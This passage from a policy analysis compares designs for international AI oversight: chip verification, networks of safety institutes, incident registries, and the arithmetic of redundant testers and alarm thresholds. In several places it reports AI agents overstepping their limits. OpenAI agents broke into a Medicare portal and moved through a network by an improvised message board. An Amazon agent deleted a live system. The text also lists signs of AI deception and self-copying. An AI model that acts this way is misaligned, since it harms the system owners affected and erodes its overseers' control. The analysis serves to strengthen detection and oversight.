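All three designs depend on American cooperation, and the treaty also needs China's. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues that neither country is likely to accept binding rules under present conditions. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little by letting other countries constrain them. China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. The UN has neither the power to enforce an agreement nor the technical capacity to keep up, and its search for consensus tends to weaken the texts it produces.

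The argument about China is stronger than the one about the United States. American law can stop Anthropic from releasing a model, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing one that matched Mythos 5 less than five months later. As the gap between American and Chinese models narrows, the United States has more to gain from an agreement that also binds Chinese developers. Recognising this interest would still be a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into Anthropic.

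Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and expect leaders to go further once they understand the risk. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis. That may be realistic, but an agency founded after a disaster would be too late to catch the danger that led to it.

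### What inspectors could check today

Verification matters to this dispute because a government will be more willing to accept limits if it can tell whether its rival is cheating, and more willing to admit inspectors if they cannot steal its secrets. Baker and colleagues' six layers are at very different stages of development. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspection could start as soon as governments allowed it, while most other methods need years of research.

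| Method | What it could establish | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Usable now, with access |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Whether a company is hiding a project | Usable now, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Where undeclared data centres are | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |
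| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power sensors, with a sample of the work run again | Whether hidden work used up computing time | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips have run, and perhaps where they are | Common in simple forms, but not secure enough against states |

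The largest sites are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could therefore find the places where companies train frontier models long before they could find everyone running a downloaded one.

Verifying a chip's location would help against smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km of the server. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from somewhere else. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no significant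 recent progress on secure chip mechanisms, and thought robust ones were two to five years away.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still don't know what they are being used for. One answer is to account for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and inspectors can verify 97% of their use in a 30-day month. The missing 3% comes to 9,000 chip-days. At 40% of top speed, that is enough for about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is below the 10²⁴ at which the treaty's ban begins. But if the owner saved the partly trained model and continued training it in the missing 3% of the next month, the total would pass that threshold. Small gaps can add up in the same way in plutonium accounting.

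A country could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but it could not easily join other groups to train a large model. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, but also physical access and monitoring.

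Testing a rival's model is also hard because the owner might submit a weaker version. A secure area on a chip could run only code that both sides had approved and confirm that the tested weights were the ones in use, without showing them to the tester. This is the best technical answer to China's objection about access. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also warn that the science of evaluation is still young, which means an agency could miss what a model can do even after proving that it had tested the right one.

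### Networks without a centre

Supporters of networks start from the same political obstacles and conclude that governments should build on what they already have. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) calls a single body premature and favours a "network of networks". *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) predicts a regime complex like the one for climate policy. Two newer proposals would give such a network new tasks. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Isaak Mengesha, University of Amsterdam) proposes a registry of emergency plans, and *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitoring service independent of developers.

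| | Linked institutions (Kerry and colleagues) | Regime complex (Carnegie Endowment) | Registry (Mengesha) | Public-data monitoring (Bollinger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would detect a danger | Any member | Different bodies for different problems | Companies and agencies, using triggers they have filed | Independent analysts |
| Who would hear of it | Those the member chooses to tell | Mainly members of the relevant body | Those named in the plans | Officials, researchers and the public |
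| Who could act | Each government at home | Governments, alone or in coalitions | Whoever filed the plan | Nobody directly |
| Cost in sovereignty | Very low | Varies with each agreement | Low for states; companies must disclose plans | Very low |
| Time | Already under way | Can start without a treaty | Needs a host authority and incentives | Could start now with charitable funding |

Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, where information can take another route if one fails. A second institute may notice what the first missed, and a warning can still get through even if one government suppresses it. They also cite Metcalfe's law, under which the effect of a network grows with the square of the number of its connection points. Ten institutes have 45 possible pairs, and 20 would have 190.

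The possible links in a network add little if nobody uses them. Internet operators exchange traffic because their own customers want it, whereas a government that discovers a powerful hacking tool may prefer to keep it secret. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later, and that its network effects also spread harmful information. The comparison with the internet is better evidence that a decentralised system can grow and last than that it will catch a danger early.

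The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons for having several institutions. First, AI poses problems, such as scientific assessment and military use, that are too different for one body to handle. Second, membership can vary, so a small group can move quickly where a universal one would stall. Third, governments can start with informal agreements while a treaty is out of reach. With several institutions, British and American testers could keep working together on K3-style tests while another forum brought in China.

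Carnegie acknowledges that with nobody in charge, institutions overlook some problems and duplicate work on others, and dissatisfied governments can set up rival bodies. It recommends agreeing on shared principles at the start and inviting a wide range of countries to some of the talks. But shared principles would not have helped Services Australia much. Its staff needed a warning sent to the right person, and each of several international bodies could have assumed that another would send it.

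*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the American think tank CFR, goes further in accepting disorder. It argues that useful rules will emerge in the places where people deploy AI, such as banks, laboratories and hospitals, and that companies should learn to work with incompatible rules. This advice is reasonable for credit decisions, where countries can live with different rules, but much less persuasive for hacking, because a model that is legal in one country can attack a hospital in another.

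### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Under Mengesha's proposal, a public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for each emergency, stating what they would do, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. If a developer planned to tell a hospital about an attack and the hospital had no one to receive the message, the two could discover this in a drill.

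Companies that filed good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a better chance of government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger they had set was met. Suppose OpenAI had promised that if its agents broke into a system, it would warn the owner within a day. It recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so it would have lost its bond by mid-August. But nobody outside OpenAI knew what it had recorded, so the authority would have needed the right to check the company's logs.

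Mengesha expects companies to resist because a public trigger would remove the room to bargain that vague promises leave them. Triggers are also hard to set. If they are too sensitive, false alarms will discredit them, and if they are not sensitive enough, harm will build up unnoticed. He replies that the registry only has to improve on having no agreed plan, even if it does not guarantee a good response. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing enough to avoid a catastrophe when they did not know where the danger point was. Governments have the same problem with AI, but they could disclose how they intend to respond even if they disagree about how likely the danger is.

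### Watching from outside

Bollinger and colleagues address loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside human direction. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear intelligence, and identified 12 kinds of trace that such a system might leave. Three deserve priority in their view:

- conversations that users have published, in which a model deceives or manipulates someone
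- signs that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself to other computers
- differences between what a system tells its operators and what it does

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already used published conversations to document hundreds of incidents. Bollinger and colleagues want a federated international service, so that no single country controls it. AI safety institutes would connect it to confidential data. The service would do roughly what ProMED and HealthMap do for disease, and governments would give up almost no sovereignty.

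The service would work best for AI in everyday use, because customers would not notice a hacking skill that a model has never used, but they do notice an outage. In December 2025, for example, an AI agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Bollinger and colleagues published their paper on 23 June 2026, four days after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The break-in fits their subject well, but outside analysts would probably have missed it because the best evidence was in OpenAI's records and on the Australian server. Bollinger and colleagues rate unexpected connections as hard to detect from outside and much easier to detect with a regulator's access. They also concede that public data alone cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Another of their most promising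 signals, traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, disappears when someone runs a downloaded model on private computers.

Neither proposal would let a network force a developer to hand over a model. A network can partly make up for this if one of its members has that power. For example, an institute in Seoul could send its findings to the EU AI Office, which could demand access to the model and order it off the European market. This would work only if the institute were free to share them and the developer's own government did not forbid it to comply.

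The lack of a shared trigger is easier to fix. Members could adopt a short list of questions, like the one governments use to decide when to notify WHO, and file their answers for likely cases in Mengesha's registry. They would have to agree on what deserved a warning, but not on when to ban a model.

### Official moves in 2026

Governments moved slightly towards both designs on 9 November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

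The promise of alerts is the most useful part, because it covers the failure in the Medicare case and OpenAI has signed it. But the Call sets no common limit on risk and no deadline for an alert, so OpenAI could have waited 29 days to write to Australia without missing one. French ambitions had once been higher. Belfield records that Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the 2025 Paris summit, had called for a World AI Organization to define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing.

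Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor would have to see it through. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking in November 2027, they will be as good at hacking as the best closed models of that spring or early summer. Even a framework agreed on time would therefore have to deal with dangerous models already in circulation.

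The UN General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. The panel could help countries agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. Belfield and the Carnegie Endowment both treat such agreement as groundwork for stronger cooperation. Neither UN body can inspect a company or order a model off the market.

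China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. It has issued a Global AI Governance Initiative and an action plan, and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led jointly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, supports a UN-centred system and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so a UN-centred system has some support among Chinese developers.

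These proposals are some evidence that China does not reject international governance altogether, but much weaker evidence that it would admit inspectors. A practical test would be whether Beijing let a body that included foreign experts examine a model like K3.1 Pro before its weights were released. The same test could apply to the United States with the next version of Mythos. In September, it would not let even the British examine a model first.

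## What the cases share and where they differ

In this table, M marks a figure calculated from recorded dates, E an estimate, and U something not publicly known.

| Case | Coverage | Detection | Notification | Response | Who could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Open-weight models; others only where a member has its own access | U | U; no deadline | U; no power to act | Developers, by refusing access; any member, by keeping its finding secret |
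| US order of June 2026 | American developers' models | At most 3 days from release (M); probably weeks from when the flaw arose (E) | U | At most 3 days to shutdown (M) | Nobody before it took effect |
| AISI after the September request | American models that Washington lets it test | U; at least 40 days without approved access to Mythos 5.1 (M) | U | U | The US government; developers |
| Medicare breach | What OpenAI noticed in its own records | At most 54 days until OpenAI noticed (M); 84 until an Australian authority knew, including OpenAI's silence (M) | At least 29 days from OpenAI's discovery to the email, 38 to the responsible officials (M) | At most 5 days from the email to work on the server (M) | OpenAI, by staying silent |
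| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The released version, from launch day | At most 45 days (M) | U | None before the weights were out | Moonshot; the Chinese government |
| Anthropic's internal models | What Anthropic let METR see | 113 days from the date assessed to METR's public review (M) | U | U | Anthropic |
| EU AI Office | Models on the EU market; internal ones disputed | 21–108 days to confirm a suspicion (E) | U; no duty to warn other countries | 7–42 days (E) | Developers that avoid the EU; the US government |
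| Disease surveillance | 196 states | Median 20 days, 1996–2014 (M) | Median 1–4 days from detection, African Region (M) | 13–29 days from official information to global alarm, three epidemics (M) | No state can veto an alarm, but any can delay a report |
| CoCom and the Toshiba sale | Goods that exporters declared honestly | At least 2 years (E) | 6–12 months from American discovery to a CoCom meeting (E) | About a year from the first approach to Japan's ban (E) | The exporter's government |
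| Chipmaking controls | Machines from three countries | Does not apply | Does not apply | 289 days for Japan, at least 451 for the Netherlands (M) | Each supplier country |
| Nuclear inspection | Declared material; undeclared sites less reliably | About 1 year at Natanz, 3 in North Korea, 10 in Iraq (E) | 1,270 days from Natanz's exposure to the Security Council (M) | About 18 months to a temporary freeze in North Korea (E) | The inspected state; the Security Council |

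The starting point for timing differs between rows. For an outbreak it is the first patient, but for most AI models it is release, which leaves out weeks of internal use. Most of the single episodes are also well known because something went wrong. Even in the best-documented case, the dates are slightly uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister dated the break-in to 18 June, not 19 June, a difference that time zones may explain.

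Notification is the least documented stage for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists incident detection, cross-border notification and rapid response among the capacities that recent harms have made more urgent. But nobody publishes a record of the warnings institutes give one another.

In most of the cases, whoever controlled the model or site could block its examination. A network of ten institutes could not make a developer hand over a model, and a single central inspectorate could not enter Iran's bombed sites. The June order was different because Washington had legal power over Anthropic. That response was the fastest in the table, but it also looks the most like a mistake.

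Response times vary most with how many parties have to act. One American department shut down two models within three days, while three friendly governments took about 15 months to restrict the same kinds of machine.

### Why several testers help

The American political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that government offices can back one another up, rejecting public administrators' traditional ideal that no two offices should do the same job. He began with an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the central step of his argument, which he took from the mathematician John von Neumann: each added part makes total failure less likely by a constant factor.

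Suppose five institutes each independently catch a certain danger half the time. The chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so at least one catches it about 97% of the time. These figures, like those in the calculations that follow, are hypothetical.

Landau also argued that overlap exposes mistakes, because an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors (passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). The Network's pilot supports this argument, since Singapore's institute found the faults in its mathematics test by comparing its results with the British and American ones.

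Landau and Chisholm, in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, called efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine ever laid on the public administration". That goes too far for AI testing, where skilled people are scarce and an institute that hires an expert may be taking them from another institute.

### When every tester fails at once

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies the case for overlap to AI, arguing that several centres of authority with overlapping jurisdictions create "resilience through redundancy". But that resilience depends on the authorities failing for different reasons.

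Suppose the five institutes all lack access to the model in the same 40% of cases. Their joint chance of catching the danger falls from 97% to 58% (0.6 × 0.97). A single body with full access and an 80% success rate would do much better. Now suppose each institute lacks access in 40% of cases, independently of the others. Each would catch 30% of dangers, and together they would catch 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), slightly more than the single body.

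The September request is closer to the first assumption. One government asked two companies to keep AISI waiting, and it could have asked them to do the same to every foreign institute. An international body would probably have had to wait too. If the body lacked access in the same 40% of cases, its success rate would fall from 80% to 48%, below the network's 58%. In these examples, a right of access matters more than the number of testers.

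Shared methods have a similar effect. Suppose the software and tests that all five institutes use cannot detect 30% of dangers, and each institute catches 71% of the rest. Each still catches half of all dangers, as before, but together they catch only 70%, and a hundred such institutes would do no better. Adding one institute that caught half of all dangers by entirely different methods would raise the total to 85%. In Ituri, the local laboratory could have repeated its standard Ebola test on every patient without finding the virus, but the laboratory in Kinshasa found it with other methods.

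The common methods in the Network's manual make it easier for one institute to believe another's warning, but they also make it more likely that all the institutes will miss the same dangerous capability. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing on how to report results while keeping some tests of their own.

### How an extra tester can do harm

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan of Stanford University replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards might make the facilities less secure.

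An added part can disable all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of jet engines. An extra engine may keep an aircraft flying when the others fail, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing weighed these risks and concluded that two engines would make its 777 safer than three or more.

With AI, a leak of the model would be the equivalent of an engine fire. Suppose each institute that holds a copy has a 2% chance of losing it to thieves. With five institutes, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. A sixth would raise the chance of catching the danger by 1.6 percentage points and the chance of a theft by 1.8. Whether a sixth is worth adding depends on how the harm from a theft compares with the harm from a missed danger, but each new tester adds much less benefit than the one before and almost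 as much risk. A test can also do damage without a theft, as when Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations during AISI's exercise.

Sagan's second reason is that people, unlike engines, may slacken when they know somebody else is also watching. He supposed that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result depends on that assumption. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

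| Effect of each added guard on everyone's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 5 guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 56% |
| Falls to 85% of its previous level (Bunn) | 75% | 87% | 92% |
| Falls to 95% of its previous level (Bunn) | 75% | 92% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, protection falls to zero with a sixth guard. Bunn considers that implausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. But he also says that no public data show how strong the effect is. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows formally that free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable, but not that this is common.

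Bunn adds that having more guards can help or hurt security. Hurried recruitment may lower standards, but guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, and more colleagues could persuade them to stay. Likewise, a small institute that depends on a developer's goodwill might be more willing to report a bad result if two others had found the same thing.

The third problem is overconfidence. Sagan attributes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly to managers' faith in a backup seal. They had doubts about launching in the cold until an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold disabled both. A developer might similarly release a model sooner because it expected several governments to test it, though none of the AI cases provides evidence of this. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force with all three of Sagan's mechanisms.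 Extra guards were counterproductive when failures spread from one part to the rest. Slackening made this worse, but overconfidence did not have that effect.

Bunn's remedy is to measure how a guard force's performance changes with its size, using the mock attacks that American nuclear plants stage with harmless weapons. AI institutes could do much the same if a developer secretly trained a known skill into a test model and gave the model to several of them. The results would show how often each institute finds the skill and whether they miss it together, and these measured figures could replace the 50% assumed above.

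### How many testers should have to agree

More testers also raise more false alarms. If each of five institutes independently has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a harmless model as dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Requiring several to agree reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed this trade-off for organisations that choose between good and bad projects. In what they call a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project alone. In a hierarchy, every level has to approve it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, while a hierarchy rejects more of both. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which approve a project when enough members agree, and worked out how much agreement is best. For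 alarms from the five institutes, the choices look like this:

| Institutes that must agree | Chance of catching a danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | Almost zero |

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. About a third of alarms will be correct if a single institute can raise one, and about four in five if two must agree. Letting a single institute raise the alarm is still better if missing a danger does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. One finding should be enough to prompt a phone call asking another institute to repeat a test, since the call takes very little effort. It makes sense to require more agreement for a shutdown order than for a warning, because a shutdown is far more disruptive. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in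 June Anthropic described its recalled model as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

The same arithmetic shows the danger of letting developers choose their regulator. If a dangerous model needs approval from only one of five institutes, and each misses the danger half the time, at least one will approve it 97% of the time. A developer of open-weight models needs only one country that permits publication.

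### From quick detection to slow response

Several testers can also save time. Suppose each of five governments takes 30 days on average to finish a task, and that the delays are independent and exponentially distributed, so that short delays are common and a few are very long. The first government finishes after 30 ÷ 5 = 6 days on average. With four left, the second finishes 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 days later, the third after another 10, the fourth after another 15 and the last after another 30, so on average the third finishes on day 23.5 and the last on day 68.5.

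A network can therefore detect a danger quickly but respond slowly if every member has to act. The next table combines the stages, assuming that one body takes an average of 30 days to detect a danger and another 30 days to act on it.

| Arrangement | Days to detect | Days to warn | Days to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five governments look and all five must act | 6 | 0 | 68.5 | 74.5 |
| One body looks and acts | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
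| Five look and one acts | 6 | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| Five look and one acts, after a 29-day silence | 6 | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Five look and one acts, after a 40-day wait for access | 46 | 0 | 30 | 76 |

The mixed arrangement in the third row is by far the fastest, but a silence as long as OpenAI's in the Medicare case, or a wait as long as AISI's for Mythos 5.1, would more than cancel its advantage. The exponential assumption also understates how long the first tester would take, because it allows for tests as short as an hour, and no serious test is that short. If every test needed at least seven days and the average stayed at 30, the first of five testers would finish after 11.6 days rather than 6.

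Reliability works the same way, because a warning system fails if any stage fails. If five institutes catch 97% of dangers but only half their warnings reach someone who can act, the system works 48% of the time. Doubling the number of institutes would raise that to 50%, while adding a second, independent channel for warnings would raise it to 73%. Landau's argument for duplication is therefore strongest for the least reliable stage, which for AI may well not be detection.

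OpenAI had several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through a network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. A rule about when to halt a test would have helped more than extra monitoring.

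The one defence of slowness is that spreading vetoes among several bodies makes it harder for anyone to capture the system, as *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues. Kahn reports that some people suspected this kind of abuse in the June order. They read it as further punishment of Anthropic, whose models President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using in February after a dispute over military contracts. Nobody has proved that, but needing a second government's consent would have made it harder to act on such a motive. The argument justifies vetoes over bans but not over warnings, which cannot take a product off the market by themselves.

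### Many detectors and one duty to notify

The calculations support a mixed design in which many bodies look for dangers, all must report their findings to one recipient, and whoever has power over the developer takes action. Some existing proposals contain parts of this design, and disease surveillance already works roughly this way. The cases also give several reasons to doubt the design.

A duty to notify would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old records, but the duty might discourage companies from doing so, because they would not have to report what they had not found and could be penalised for anything they did find. The duty would have to come with an obligation to monitor and some protection for those who report promptly. South Africa's experience with Omicron suggests that frightened governments find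 it hard to honour such protection.

A duty to report dangers to a single body is already taking shape, but that body is the US government. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary lifted the June order in exchange for promises that included reporting malicious activity to the US government. Anthropic also agreed to join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. If other developers make similar commitments, US officials may soon hear of most dangers first, and allies will depend on them to pass on the news.

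Many of the means of detecting dangerous capabilities do not exist yet either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined the rules of countries and blocs outside the two leading AI powers. About half of their bans on particular uses of AI are binding law, but only a fifth of their bans on dangerous capabilities are. Two-fifths of the capability bans name a way to detect a breach. The EU, Brazil, South Korea and India name a detection method for most of their bans of both kinds. Elsewhere, national bodies required to share their findings could have few to share.

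Sharing information widely also risks spreading the danger. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* concludes that any workable arrangement needs tiers of access, controlled channels or delayed release of sensitive details. The risk is manageable for a first warning because the recipient doesn't need instructions for the attack. Services Australia needed to know which server was vulnerable, and a hospital needs to know which software to fix.

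North Korea is a stronger argument for a central body with its own rights. The IAEA's inspectors found the plutonium discrepancy because they had a right to take samples, whereas national testers that depend on invitations would have needed permission. A mixed design could have this advantage if the single recipient, or a member such as the EU AI Office acting on its behalf, could order a test, but developers' home governments would have to allow it.

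A mixed design could not have stopped the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights without China's cooperation. But a warning from AISI on launch day would have given defenders up to 45 more days to prepare than its published results did.

Requiring one tester's finding for a warning and two for a lasting ban would have added little delay in June, although Commerce acted fast by consulting nobody, which seems to count against any design that adds a step. In the illustration, the second institute reports 7.5 days after the first, and the department could have imposed a temporary halt while it waited. Anthropic itself told the government that federal officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts". A repeat test would have supplied such facts, and might have shown within days that much weaker models could do the same work.

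No reporting rule can remove the kind of delay seen with chipmaking controls and Iran's uranium, because it came from what governments were willing or legally able to do. From the day Washington published its rules, Japan and the Netherlands knew what it wanted, and the IAEA's members have known since June 2025 that inspectors cannot verify Iran's stockpile.
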